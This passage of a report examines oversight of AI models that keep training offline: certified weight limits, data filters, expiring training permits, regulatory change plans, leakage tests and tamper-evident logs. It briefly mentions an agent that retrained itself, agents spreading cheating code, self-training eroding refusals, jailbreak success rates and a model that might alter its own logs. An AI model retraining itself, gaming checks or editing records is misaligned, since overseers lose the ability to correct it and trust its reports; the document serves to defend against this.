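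For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the team used ResNet18, which has about 11 million weights. They trained the whole network on the first task, then trained and certified only the classifier at the end for later ones. Accuracy was again competitive. When the task stayed the same but the kinds of picture changed, the guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than what the uncertified methods reached, as expected of a worst case.

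In the experiments with language models, the team certified even less of the network. They froze large embedding models from OpenAI, Alibaba and others, which turn a text into a list of numbers, and trained a single layer on top to recognise hate speech in one dataset. They certified a box for that layer, then trained it on five other datasets. OpenAI's model produces 3,072 numbers by default, so a layer with two outputs has about 6,000 weights. The team did the same with a layer that classifies reviews as positive, neutral or negative, training it first on English and then on other languages. The guarantees were high enough to be useful, and accuracy on the new data was sometimes slightly lower than without a box and sometimes equal or higher.

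Anisimov and colleagues applied the same method to agents. In the Frozen Lake experiment, an agent confined to a certified box made only safe journeys on the first lake and still solved the second every time. On lakes of up to 8 by 8 squares, the agents stayed perfectly safe on the first lake but performed modestly worse on the second at the largest size.

So the clearest success comes from a game with a few dozen squares. Nobody in these studies certified a model that writes text.

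### A certificate covers only what it states

A box certified for recognising hate speech comes with no guarantee about medical advice. The original method also limits only an average, so a model can meet the limit while failing completely on one kind of request. Anisimov and colleagues avoid this by requiring safety in each dangerous position separately. If three of an agent's four possible moves are safe and their combined probability is above 3/4, at least one safe move has a probability above 1/4 and the unsafe move has a probability below 1/4, so the most likely move is safe. But this requires a complete list of dangerous positions, which is feasible for a grid but not for everything a person might ask. It also assumes that the agent always takes its most likely action, whereas language models usually choose among likely words at random.

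A developer can certify several properties and keep the vehicle's weights inside the overlap of their boxes, but this leaves less room to learn. It can also add a margin to account for testing only a sample of requests. With 1,000 test requests not used to construct the box, 95 per cent confidence requires a margin of √(ln 20 / 2,000), or 3.9 percentage points. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 10 per cent therefore requires a calculated worst case of 6.1 per cent or less on the sample. The guarantee applies only to requests like those in the sample. Notes that the vehicle adds to its own instructions change the inputs, so keeping the weights inside a box would not have prevented the loss of refusals that Shao and colleagues saw in their note-keeping agent.

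Interval bounds are harder to use on large models because they get looser with every layer. The method doesn't track how quantities depend on each other. If a unit's value h lies between 1.5 and 2.5 and a later layer calculates h − h, the true answer is 0, but the interval method gives a range from −1 to 1. Over dozens of layers, such errors grow until the only box that passes is tiny. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that this can effectively freeze early layers, but they say the method still works with a model of any size if only a small part of it learns.

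The survey company could follow this advice literally by freezing the language model and letting each vehicle train only a small hazard detector that reads the model's internal signals. The detector's weights would have to stay inside a box certified to keep it recognising known hazards. The vehicle would learn about terrain, and the language model's refusals would stay as the company tested them. The language model would learn nothing, which may be an acceptable loss on many missions.

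### Room to move is not always room to learn

Good evidence supports the objection that a tight limit prevents the adaptation that justified local training. When Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained the digit network inside an ordinary box, its accuracy on the second task reached only 0.20. The largest boxes were not the best either, because as the optimiser kept widening a box, it gave more and more room to weights that hardly affected the output and almost none to those the next task needed. The team therefore saved boxes from early in the process.

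A small sample of data from the next task helped a great deal. With it, the team could freeze the 82.5 per cent of weights that mattered least to that task and calculate a box for the rest, and average accuracy rose to 0.73. Without a sample, the best version reached 0.39, and results varied greatly between runs. The survey company could use recordings from earlier journeys as its sample, but they would help least in terrain unlike any it had visited, where the vehicles most need to adapt.

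Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, found large regions in which a trained network's outputs on a given dataset hardly change. In one small network, the weights could typically move about 300 times as far along directions in these regions as along random ones. Keeping a device's updates within such regions might not make them safe, because the safe distances are statistical. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 90 per cent of the directions in a region are safe up to a tested distance, so a night's training might still follow one of the remaining directions.

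Most of this freedom would also be useless to a vehicle. When the researchers added new images of the same kind, 94 to 99 per cent of the freedom in the hidden layers remained, and adding photographs of house numbers gave similar results. A direction that leaves the answers to new inputs unchanged cannot help the network learn about those inputs. Only the small part of the freedom that affects new inputs but not old ones is useful. Limits therefore need not be equally tight in every direction, but a region's size is a poor measure of how much a model can learn inside it.

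### Filtering what a vehicle learns from

Limits on weights work regardless of the training data, while a filter tries to keep bad data out of it. In *FedDetox*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a filter small enough for a phone by training MobileBERT, a network with 25 million weights, to imitate the judgements of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion. The filter checks each request before the device trains on it.

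In the experiment, ten simulated devices shared about 16,000 examples, 40 per cent of them harmful requests with compliant answers. The devices trained adapters for a Qwen2.5 chat model with 1.5 billion weights over 100 rounds of federated learning. When the filter flagged an example, the device used it to train the model to prefer a standard refusal to the harmful answer.

| Model | Direct harmful requests that succeed | Automated jailbreaks that succeed | TruthfulQA score |
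|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 67.0% | 46.9% |
| Trained without a filter | 30.8% | 77.0% | 33.9% |
| Trained with FedDetox | 14.0% | 61.0% | 38.9% |

When the devices only discarded flagged examples, 25.6 per cent of direct harmful requests succeeded, so most of the benefit came from training the model on refusals instead. The model still answered 94.4 per cent of harmless questions that sounded dangerous. But its score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, recovered less than half of what it had lost compared with training on clean data alone, and most automated jailbreaks still worked.

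The harmful examples were easy to filter out because they were openly harmful, unlike the selected harmless requests in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiment. A survey vehicle needs different filters, such as one that excludes readings outside an instrument's physical range or days on which two sensors disagreed. Any such filter should stay frozen, since one that learned from the vehicle's recordings could drift along with the model.

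### Permission to train that runs out

All these limits let the vehicle keep training for as long as the blackout lasts, whereas a permit that expires would stop it. The nearest existing designs are proposals for controlling AI chips, known as *offline licensing*. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence as a small signed file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles. The chip verifies the signature, records the serial number so that the licence can't be reused, and counts down the cycles as it works. At zero, it halts until it receives another licence.

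The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use that up in 7.7 days, so a 60-day blackout would take eight licences, which the vehicle could carry from the start. However, switching the chip off forfeits the rest of the current licence, so a vehicle that shut down its computer every day would need 60. The tamper-resistant memory that records used licences may have only tens or hundreds of free bits.

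*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a stricter design with thousands of small locks spread across the chip. Each lock starts at zero when the power comes on, and in the main version it accepts only a licence that answers a random number it has just generated, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. This protects well against thieves, but a survey vehicle that lost power on day 12 would have no working computer until the company could reach it. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback. The older, weaker design suits a planned blackout better.

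*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a chip that shuts down or slows down when its licence expires. Both responses affect use of the model as well as training, so either could strand a vehicle that needs its model to drive. The company could instead run nightly training on a second processor and require a licence only for that one. More simply, the training program could require a signed permit for, say, 500 training steps. Counting steps is better than counting days because the model does not change while the vehicle is idle, and a wrong clock cannot extend the permit.

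How well the counter must resist attack depends on who might attack it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a hardware-security expert reports that whenever researchers in the field obtained a hardware security module, a device built to protect secret keys, they broke its guarantees. Someone who captures a drone may therefore soon be able to get around its permit. A survey vehicle in the wilderness mainly needs protection from software faults and its own model, so a counter that the model cannot write to would probably be enough.

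When the permit runs out, the vehicle should stop learning by default. It keeps the weights it has been driving with, so its behaviour doesn't change suddenly and no further drift accumulates. If those weights are inside a certified box, freezing them also preserves the guarantee.

Reverting to the approved version also makes sense when there is a sign of trouble, such as a failed onboard test or an alarm on accumulated drift. This restores tested behaviour but discards what the vehicle learned about its surroundings, so it should happen while the vehicle is parked on easy ground. The company should also rehearse it before departure with the kind of notes and maps the vehicle will accumulate, because the approved version has never worked with them.

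A device should stop operating only if stopping is harmless and the approved version of its model is no longer fit for the job. A vehicle on a flood plain, for example, may be safer driving home with an outdated model than staying where it is.

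## Tests and rules for changes declared in advance

Researchers have not yet certified a range for each weight within which a model that writes text is sure to stay safe. A developer can limit the model's behaviour instead, by stating before it is disconnected which decisions training may change and later checking that the others stayed the same. Some regulators already accept changes to AI systems on this basis.

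### Approval before the change exists

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, a manufacturer describes future changes to a device in its first application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects such plans to be particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve (*FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024).

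According to another law firm, Ballard Spahr (2025), the manufacturer's plan lists specific, limited changes that the manufacturer can verify. The manufacturer also states how often the changes may happen, whether they are automatic or manual, and whether they are global (the same on every device) or local (can differ from site to site). If a change is not in the plan, or fails the plan's acceptance criteria, the manufacturer has to make a new submission.

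In these terms, the survey fleet's training is automatic, local and nightly. The FDA's scheme provides for such learning, at least on paper. But a vehicle cannot make a new submission on night 12 of a blackout, so a plan for the fleet would need a default, such as keeping the previous night's weights whenever the new ones fail a test.

The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The FDA issued it on 18 August 2025, after a December 2024 version, according to *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025). The guidance is not binding, although the plans have a basis in statute.

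The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. A high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment, and another after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives an exception for systems that continue to learn. Their changes do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the first assessment must have covered these changes.

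The exception for learning systems is already law, but the obligations it eases do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. It rewrote another paragraph of Article 43 but did not change the exception.

The survey company might not benefit from the exception if its vehicles count as machinery. The July regulation took machinery out of the AI Act's main rules and obliged the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery law instead. The Commission does not have to carry over Article 43, so the company would have to find out how the machinery law treats learned changes.

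### The Pentagon's answer is to test again

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the armed services to test any changes they make to an autonomous weapon after its initial operational tests. They must also watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for further testing. Learned changes count too, and the Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, gives machine learning as an example of what would require a retest.

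Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. An approval could therefore leave some room for learning, but changes would still have to be tested. On a plain reading, a drone that retrained itself under jamming should not use its new weights until they had passed a test, which would have to run on the drone.

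The directive still appears to be in force. DoD (2024) issued a manual under it on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and DoD's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025) lists the directive among current policies. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued in July for updating the directive's definitions. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, so the survey company could ignore it.

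The American and European rules on declared changes both assume that a developer can show that an update changed only what it was meant to change. Usama and Qadir (2026) knew of no method that produced such evidence for language models, so *Where Did the Update Go?* presents one they built.

### Counting changed decisions outside a declared region

The developer begins by declaring a region E, the set of inputs on which the update may change the model's decisions. The survey company might declare requests to plan a route across loose ground. Reading instruments, summarising logs and refusing dangerous requests would all lie outside the region. With f₀ for the old model and f₁ for the updated one, *leakage* is

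λ = P(f₁ decides differently from f₀ | the input is outside E)

To measure it, the tester puts the same inputs to both models and counts how often their decisions differ.

The developer must define the region before training. Otherwise it could look at which decisions had changed, draw the region around them and report no leakage. Usama and Qadir prevent this with a *hash*, a short string calculated from a file's contents. The developer writes a description of the region, publishes the description's hash and then trains the model. If anyone later alters the description, its hash will no longer match the published one.

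A developer could also cheat by declaring a region that includes everything. A certificate should therefore state what share of the model's normal inputs the region covers.

The test needs no labels, which is a great advantage in a blackout. A vehicle can compare its model's interpretation of an unfamiliar reading with the approved version's without knowing whether either is correct. However, the test also counts improvements outside the region as leakage.

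A more familiar test, a limit on changes across all inputs, would reject useful updates. In one of Usama and Qadir's experiments, the region covered 8.9 per cent of the inputs and the update changed 23.7 per cent of the decisions there, so it would have changed 2.1 per cent of all decisions even with no leakage outside the region.

An accuracy test can fail in the opposite direction. After one model was trained on medical questions, its accuracy on other subjects rose by only 1.1 points, but 9.9 per cent of its decisions on those subjects had changed. Many had gone from right to wrong and slightly more from wrong to right, so the changes mostly cancelled out in the average.

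### Why 158 queries are enough

Suppose the company will accept leakage of up to 5 per cent, and wants at most a 5 per cent chance of certifying a model that leaks more. If the true leakage were exactly 5 per cent, the chance of 59 random queries showing no change would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 per cent. So 59 queries without a change are enough, provided the tester chose that number beforehand and looked at the result only once.

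Testers usually watch the results come in and stop when they look good, which gives a bad model many chances to pass by luck. Usama and Qadir simulated updates whose leakage was exactly at a 2 per cent limit. When the tester recalculated an ordinary 95 per cent bound after every five queries, 33 per cent of these updates passed at some point.

Their own bound stays valid however often the tester looks. After t queries with S changed decisions, the tester calculates, for each possible leakage p,

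M(p) = B(1 + S, 1 + t − S) / (pˢ (1 − p)ᵗ⁻ˢ)

where B is a standard function called the beta function. M(p) works like the winnings of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the claim that the leakage is p. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the chance that the winnings ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20. Once they do reach 20, the tester can reject p. The upper bound on leakage is the largest p that the tester cannot yet reject.

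With no changes the formula becomes simple:

M(p) = 1 / ((t + 1)(1 − p)ᵗ)

To rule out leakage above 5 per cent, the tester needs (t + 1) × 0.95ᵗ to be no more than 0.05. The value is 0.0503 after 157 queries and 0.0481 after 158. The tester can therefore certify leakage of at most 5 per cent after 158 queries outside the region if none of them shows a change.

Changes make the test longer. The tester needs 210 queries with one change and 254 with two. A stricter limit also requires more queries. Certifying 2 per cent takes 451 without a change. Usama and Qadir also give a variant for a tester who fixes the limit beforehand, which would need at most 72 queries to certify 5 per cent.

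Testing all 50 vehicles makes it more likely that at least one will pass falsely by chance. To keep the risk of any false certificate in the fleet at 5 per cent, the company can allow each vehicle a fiftieth of that risk, or 0.1 per cent. This raises the number of queries needed per vehicle only from 158 to 242.

### Narrow training has wide effects

Usama and Qadir used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven areas. They took a model's decision to be the answer letter to which it assigned the highest probability. They trained one adapter on 2,000 medical exam questions and another on 2,000 legal questions. A third learned an invented office rule to file science and technology news under business.

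Only about 7 to 36 per cent of the changed decisions fell inside the declared region. The figures in the table come from one training run per adapter, on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. The last column is for adapters trained with *anchoring*, a remedy explained below.

| Model and update | Changed decisions inside the region | Leakage | Leakage with anchoring |
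|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 33.5% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen, legal | 24.0% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen, office rule | 9.7% | 21.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama, medical | 25.2% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Llama, legal | 22.3% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama, office rule | 7.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

The office rule did the most damage because the models learned to prefer option C. In the training questions, business was always C and science was always D. More than 80 per cent of the decisions that changed outside the region moved to C. When the team shuffled the options, Qwen's leakage fell from 21.8 to 7.9 per cent. A survey vehicle could learn a similar shortcut if the safest route usually came first in its list of choices.

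Descriptions of an update's purpose predicted which decisions outside the declared region would change little better than guessing did. A short pilot run predicted them much better in seven of eight cases. The survey company could therefore run its nightly training briefly before departure, note which decisions change, and include many similar ones in later tests. Declaring a larger region is a poor solution, because the team would have had to declare 19 to 40 per cent of all inputs to keep leakage at 5 per cent.

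Leakage closely followed the KL divergence between the old and new models on inputs outside the region. Usama and Qadir found a rank correlation of 0.94 across 256 variants, produced from six models with several kinds of training (1 would mean that both measures ranked the variants identically).

A simple condition helps to explain this. Let g be the gap between the old model's probabilities for its two best options. An update can reverse the decision only if

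KL(old‖new) ≥ g²/2

Close decisions change first as the updated model diverges from the old one. If the old model gives its two best options 52 and 48 per cent, the gap is 0.04, and a divergence of 0.0008 may be enough to reverse their order. If it gives them 90 and 10 per cent, reversing the order takes a divergence of at least 0.32.

Counting decisions can miss changes in how often a model refuses. In the example at the start, a model's probability of refusing a request fell from 90 to 60 per cent, a divergence of 0.23. The leakage is zero because refusing is still the more likely option, but a model that chooses at random according to these probabilities would now comply four times as often. For refusals, the company should monitor the probabilities as well as the decisions.

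### Anchoring a model to its old decisions

Several common remedies did not reduce leakage enough. A penalty on changes to the weights, similar in spirit to FedProx, left it at 6.7 to 20.4 per cent. Replaying 1,000 of the old model's decisions during training reduced Qwen's leakage to about 6.5 per cent. Keeping the model close to its old answers on general chat text barely helped.

Anchoring worked better. During training, the model also receives questions of the kind it will face in use, without correct answers, and pays a penalty if its decisions move away from the old model's. Training minimises

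error on new data + β · average KL(old‖new) on the anchor questions

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike FedProx, anchoring lets the weights move as long as the decisions stay similar.

None of the ordinary adapters in the table could get a 5 per cent certificate. With anchoring, and in some cases a higher β, the medical, legal and office-rule adapters all got one on both models after 200 to 1,750 queries. The team then retrained these adapters with new random seeds, and they passed again on questions held back until the end.

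Anchoring kept the office rule intact but reduced the Qwen model's gain on medical questions from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2. Anchoring also failed in some cases. It did not reliably bring leakage below 5 per cent in a Mistral model, and leakage stayed as high as 20 per cent when the team trained all the weights at higher learning rates.

The anchor questions must have the same format as the decisions they protect, but their subject matters less. The survey company already has suitable questions in the logs of earlier journeys. If the vehicle trains an adapter, it does not need a second copy of the model for the comparison, because the training program can switch the adapter off to get the approved version's answer.

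Reinforcement learning, which preserved old abilities comparatively well in earlier studies, had mixed results here. Training on maths problems with checkable answers caused only 0.8 to 2.0 per cent leakage in the two main models, but they hardly improved at maths. A smaller model with 1.5 billion weights improved by 8.1 points, but the training also changed the substance of 36 per cent of its short factual answers on other subjects, compared with about 6 per cent from numerical noise alone.

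### Conversation never passed

Computers process requests in batches, and a different batch size causes slightly different rounding, which can change a close decision even when the model is the same. For answer letters, this numerical noise changed 0.4 to 1.2 per cent of decisions, depending on the model. No test of raw decisions can certify that leakage is below that level.

In a long response, one different word can change everything after it. Usama and Qadir gave 2,000 ordinary chat prompts to the unchanged models twice, with different batch sizes, and had another language model judge whether the content was substantially the same. The content differed in 21.4 per cent of Qwen's responses and 11.4 per cent of Llama's. After ordinary updates, it differed in 40 to 51 per cent of responses. Anchoring brought Qwen's rate close to that of the unchanged model, but no version of either model,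 including the unchanged ones, could be certified at 5 or even 10 per cent.

The survey company could still use the test by turning more of the model's work into decisions it can compare, such as choosing between three routes or classifying a reading as normal or faulty. It cannot certify the model's written explanations this way.

Training can also change a model's decisions to refuse. On 720 unsafe requests, training on medical questions changed 1.4 to 2.1 per cent of refusals, compared with 0.3 to 1.0 per cent from noise. Anchoring made no measurable difference. These changes are much smaller than those Shao and colleagues or Liu, Fu and Ho found after self-training, but they are not reassuring, because each adapter came from a single run of 250 steps, whereas a vehicle would train every night for two months.

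Refusals need their own certificate because leakage is an average, which can be low even when an update changes most answers of one kind. One anchored update, which taught 400 false facts to Qwen, leaked only 5.3 per cent overall but changed 89 per cent of the answers to closely related questions. The company should therefore test refusals separately, on at least 158 harmful requests.

### Sixty updates at 5 per cent each

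A certificate for one night's update compares the new model with the previous night's. Leakage from successive updates can add up, because each may change different decisions. If ℓₜ is the share of all inputs on which update t causes a change outside its region, then after T updates

total drift outside all declared regions ≤ ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T

If each night adds 5 per cent, the limit reaches 100 per cent after 20 nights and 300 per cent after 60. A vehicle could therefore pass its test every night and still return with no guarantee.

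To keep the total at 5 per cent, each update could leak only 0.083 per cent. If the company also divided the permitted error among the 60 tests, the vehicle would have to answer about 20,400 queries a night without changing a single decision. Numerical noise alone would probably change about 80 of those decisions, even in the steadiest model that Usama and Qadir measured. So this plan would fail even if the training were harmless, unless the company used software that gives identical results for every batch size.

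Comparing each night's model directly with the approved version is much better, because the limit then applies to all the drift so far. The company has to divide only the error by 60, not the limit, and a vehicle needs 246 queries a night without a change, or 14,760 over the blackout.

Usama and Qadir tried both methods on a chain of four different updates, all with anchoring. The true drift from the original model was 4.3 per cent for Qwen and 5.8 per cent for Llama. Adding up the four certificates gave upper limits of 12.0 and 17.6 per cent, while direct comparison gave 5.2 and 6.8 per cent. Without anchoring, the true drift reached 19.0 and 41.1 per cent.

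The protection that direct comparison provides still depends on how regions are declared. If the company declares one region before departure and keeps it for all 60 nights, everything outside that region remains protected. If it lets each vehicle declare a new region every night, the guarantee excludes all of those regions, which together could cover most of the model's work.

The vehicle should also use new test questions each night. It loads only models that pass, so the questions influence which model it trains next. If it reused the same questions for many nights, it could end up with a model that does well on them and worse on others. The company can load all 14,760 questions before departure, or the vehicle can set aside part of each day's log for testing and never train on it.

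A single test after the vehicles return would be cheaper, but a nightly test can stop a bad version before it guides a vehicle.

### When the blackout brings different questions

A certificate applies only to the mix of inputs in the test. Suppose fog appears in 1 per cent of the test questions outside the region, and an update changes the model's decision on all of the foggy questions and no others. The leakage is 1 per cent, well within the limit. If the vehicles then spend weeks in a foggy valley, where fog appears in 30 per cent of the questions outside the region, the leakage there is 30 per cent.

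Usama and Qadir give a general limit for this. If no kind of question is more than w times as common in the field as in the test, then

leakage in the field ≤ w × leakage in the test

In the example, w is 30. To guarantee at most 5 per cent in the valley, the company would have to certify about 0.17 per cent beforehand, which is again below the noise. If the vehicles meet something that never appeared in the test, w has no upper limit and the certificate doesn't cover it.

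To test a related problem, the team took the anchor questions from some subjects and measured leakage on others. With strong anchoring, seven of eight updates still stayed within the 5 per cent limit, and the eighth leaked 5.5 per cent. With weaker anchoring, one update leaked 10.1 per cent. All the questions were multiple-choice, and the team did not test the gradual change in inputs that a long journey would bring.

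The best protection is to draw test questions from the blackout. Because the test needs no labels, the vehicle can put each day's questions to both the approved version and the new one. It should choose them at random from the whole day's log, since 158 questions about the same hillside would be nearly identical. The company can repeat the test on the complete log when the vehicle returns.

This leaves a gap of one day. A vehicle that enters its first fog bank on the morning of day 31 is using weights that it tested on questions from day 30.

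## Tamper-evident records of what a model learned

A vehicle that tests its model every night returns with 60 test results that the company did not see at the time. The company can rely on them only if the vehicle also kept a record that nobody could have altered unnoticed. The record must show which data the model trained on, which training steps it took, which weights resulted, and the order in which all this happened. It must also show that nothing is missing.

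Ordinary training logs are rarely this detailed. Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026) point out in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* that existing tools describe whole datasets and models. They cannot show whether a model trained on a particular example, when it did so, or whether the log is still intact.

A full description of a training step includes more than the model's weights. Most training programs also keep running averages of recent changes, a schedule for the step size, the state of the random-number generator and their place in the data. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) saves all of these at every checkpoint, because leaving one out can change what the training does next even if the weights look right.

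### Fingerprints in a chain

Usama and Qadir hashed the description of an update before training so that later changes to it could be detected. Weights and data can be hashed for the same purpose. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, whatever the size of the file. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

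A *hash chain* is a list of records in which each contains a fingerprint of the one before. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, builds one for models that keep learning. With Wₜ for the weights after update t and Bₜ for the batch of data that produced them,

h₀ = Hash(W₀)

hₜ = Hash(Wₜ ‖ hₜ₋₁ ‖ Hash(Bₜ))

where ‖ joins pieces of data end to end. On a survey vehicle, h₀ is the fingerprint of the approved version. The hash for night 20 depends on that night's weights and recordings and on the hash for night 19, which depends on night 18, and so on back to the start. Nagaraj tried this on ten updates to a tiny classifier. Adding 0.01 to the weights at step 3 changed all eight hashes from step 3 to step 10.

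The formula takes the weights as input, so anyone checking the chain needs a copy of every version. If the formula used a hash of the weights instead, the company could check the record's order and completeness even for nights whose weights the vehicle had deleted.

The company may also want to check one training example without handling the rest. Chen and colleagues hash each log entry, then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until a single hash remains, called the *Merkle root*. For a night with 267 examples, nine hashes can prove that an example belongs to the set.

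All this takes up very little space. The table assumes a model with 7 billion weights and a LoRA adapter of the size described at the start, attached to 128 of the model's grids. Each night's 267 examples are short texts of about 2 kilobytes apiece.

| What the vehicle keeps | Each night | One vehicle, 60 nights | Fleet of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain entry | 200 bytes | 12 KB | 600 KB |
| Training examples | 0.5 MB | 32 MB | 1.6 GB |
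| Adapter with its training state | 98 MB | 5.9 GB | 295 GB |
| All the weights, without training state | 14 GB | 840 GB | 42 TB |

Photographs or raw instrument readings would take far more space than text, but a cheap drive could still hold everything for a vehicle that trains an adapter. If a vehicle trains all its weights, the complete training state would take about six times the space listed in the last row.

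### The company holds only the first hash

A hash chain exposes an edit only to someone who already holds a later hash. Suppose that on day 45 an intruder gets into a vehicle's computer and replaces the recordings from night 20. The stored hash for that night no longer matches the recordings, but the intruder can recalculate it and all the later ones, probably within a minute, and the chain will be consistent again.

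In Nagaraj's system this would fail, because log entries go straight to a ledger that the model's owner cannot edit. Chen and colleagues send each Merkle root to a blockchain, which serves as an independent public record. Neither method is possible during a blackout, so the company holds only h₀, which it could calculate before the vehicle left.

Besides a thief, a contractor might alter the log to hide a mistake, or a model with permission to write files might change it while trying to fix something else, much as Irregular's agent retrained itself.

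Even a moment of contact helps a great deal, because a single 32-byte hash, once sent, lets developers detect any later change to the records before it. SpIRIT's daily allowance of about a megabyte could have held roughly 30,000 of these hashes. A fleet with no contact at all needs another method.

### Keys that the vehicle destroys

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a log for devices, such as electronic wallets, that only occasionally connect to a trusted computer. The device protects each entry with a secret key and destroys that key right afterwards.

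Before departure, the company and the vehicle agree on a secret starting key, A₀. For each entry j, the vehicle then takes four steps:

1. It encrypts the entry with a key derived from Aⱼ.
2. It adds the encrypted entry to a hash chain, which gives the hash Yⱼ.
3. It calculates a tag, Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ). A MAC, or message authentication code, is a short string that only someone who knows the key can produce.
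4. It calculates the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = Hash(Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ.

Because nobody can run a hash backwards, an intruder who arrives on day 45 finds the key for the next entry but cannot work out any earlier key. The intruder therefore cannot read the entry for night 20 or replace it with one that has a valid tag. The company kept A₀, so it can calculate every key and check every tag when the vehicle returns.

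Deleting entries leaves traces too. If the intruder removes nights 41 to 44 and renumbers the rest, the tags no longer match the keys for their positions. If the intruder cuts off the end of the log, it lacks the closing entry that the vehicle writes when its mission ends. A vehicle that breaks down halfway also leaves no closing entry, so the company would know that the log was incomplete but not why.

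The design makes deletion visible but cannot prevent it. Schneier and Kelsey note that prevention requires a medium that nobody can overwrite, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. The design also doesn't protect entries made after the break-in. From day 45 the intruder has valid keys and can log anything, and a careful intruder might leave the old entries alone and carry on as if nothing had happened. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) replies to an email in which Kelsey warned that such logs work only if the machine is "honest" when it writes them. If the nightly training program has been logging the wrong data since departure, all the tags will be valid even though every entry is false.

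The company could also forge the whole log, because it knows A₀, so a regulator investigating an accident would have to trust that it hadn't. Digital signatures solve this problem, since anyone can check a signature with a public key but only the holder of the private key can create one. Kelsey's email credits Jason Holt with extending the design to use signatures.

Schneier and Kelsey also let devices store evidence of each other's logs. When two vehicles meet, each writes the other's latest hash into its own log. To hide a later change to one vehicle's history, someone would also have to alter the other's log, which may be 100 kilometres away. Each vehicle's hash is therefore copied outside the vehicle even during a blackout. A hash contains nothing for a model to imitate, unlike the shared code that spread cheating among Vaid's agents.

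### What protected hardware adds

The design depends on the vehicle erasing its old keys. If the current key is only in working memory, a power cut destroys it and the log cannot continue. If it is saved to a drive, old copies may survive there. A separate security chip avoids both problems by storing the key and outputting only the tags.

Such a chip can also provide *attestation*, a signed statement about which software or weights a device is running. The chip hashes a program as it loads and signs the hash with a private key that never leaves the chip. The company compares the hash with that of the program it approved. Normally the company first sends a random number for the chip to include in the statement, so nobody can reuse an old one. During a blackout, the chip could instead include the latest hash in the chain, which would tie each night's entry to the software that wrote it.

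Attestation partly addresses Kelsey's warning. An intruder who replaced the logging program could continue the log but could not produce the right attestations. But someone who took over the approved program after it had loaded might still go unnoticed.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using protected hardware to show that the model under evaluation has the same code and weights as the one in use. This would suit a returning vehicle, because someone could otherwise submit a clean copy of the model for testing. The paper also describes a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and saves snapshots of the chip's memory. An inspector can compare these snapshots with the work the owner declared.

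The private key is the weak point, because anyone who extracts it can sign false statements. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. As with permits to train, protection too weak for a captured drone may be enough for a survey vehicle.

### Repeating the training

The most direct way to check a record is to repeat the training it describes and compare the weights. The rounding noise that disturbed Usama and Qadir's tests makes this harder. It arises because computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. With three digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums among many units, in an order that can depend on the hardware, software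 and batch size. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so tiny differences can grow.

Software that gives identical results for every batch size removes part of this noise. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which sending one prompt 1,000 times produced 80 different responses without such software and one with it. But this consistency is lost when the GPU or software version changes.

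One solution is to tolerate small differences. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, save checkpoints during a run and later repeat a few short segments, chosen at random. Each segment starts from its own checkpoint, so rounding differences have little time to grow. If a fraction s of the segments is fabricated, repeating k of them exposes at least one with a probability of at least

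1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If a tenth of the segments are fabricated, checking 29 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of including at least one fabricated segment. The trainer must not be able to predict which segments the checker will pick. On networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, these checks took less than 1.5 seconds per run.

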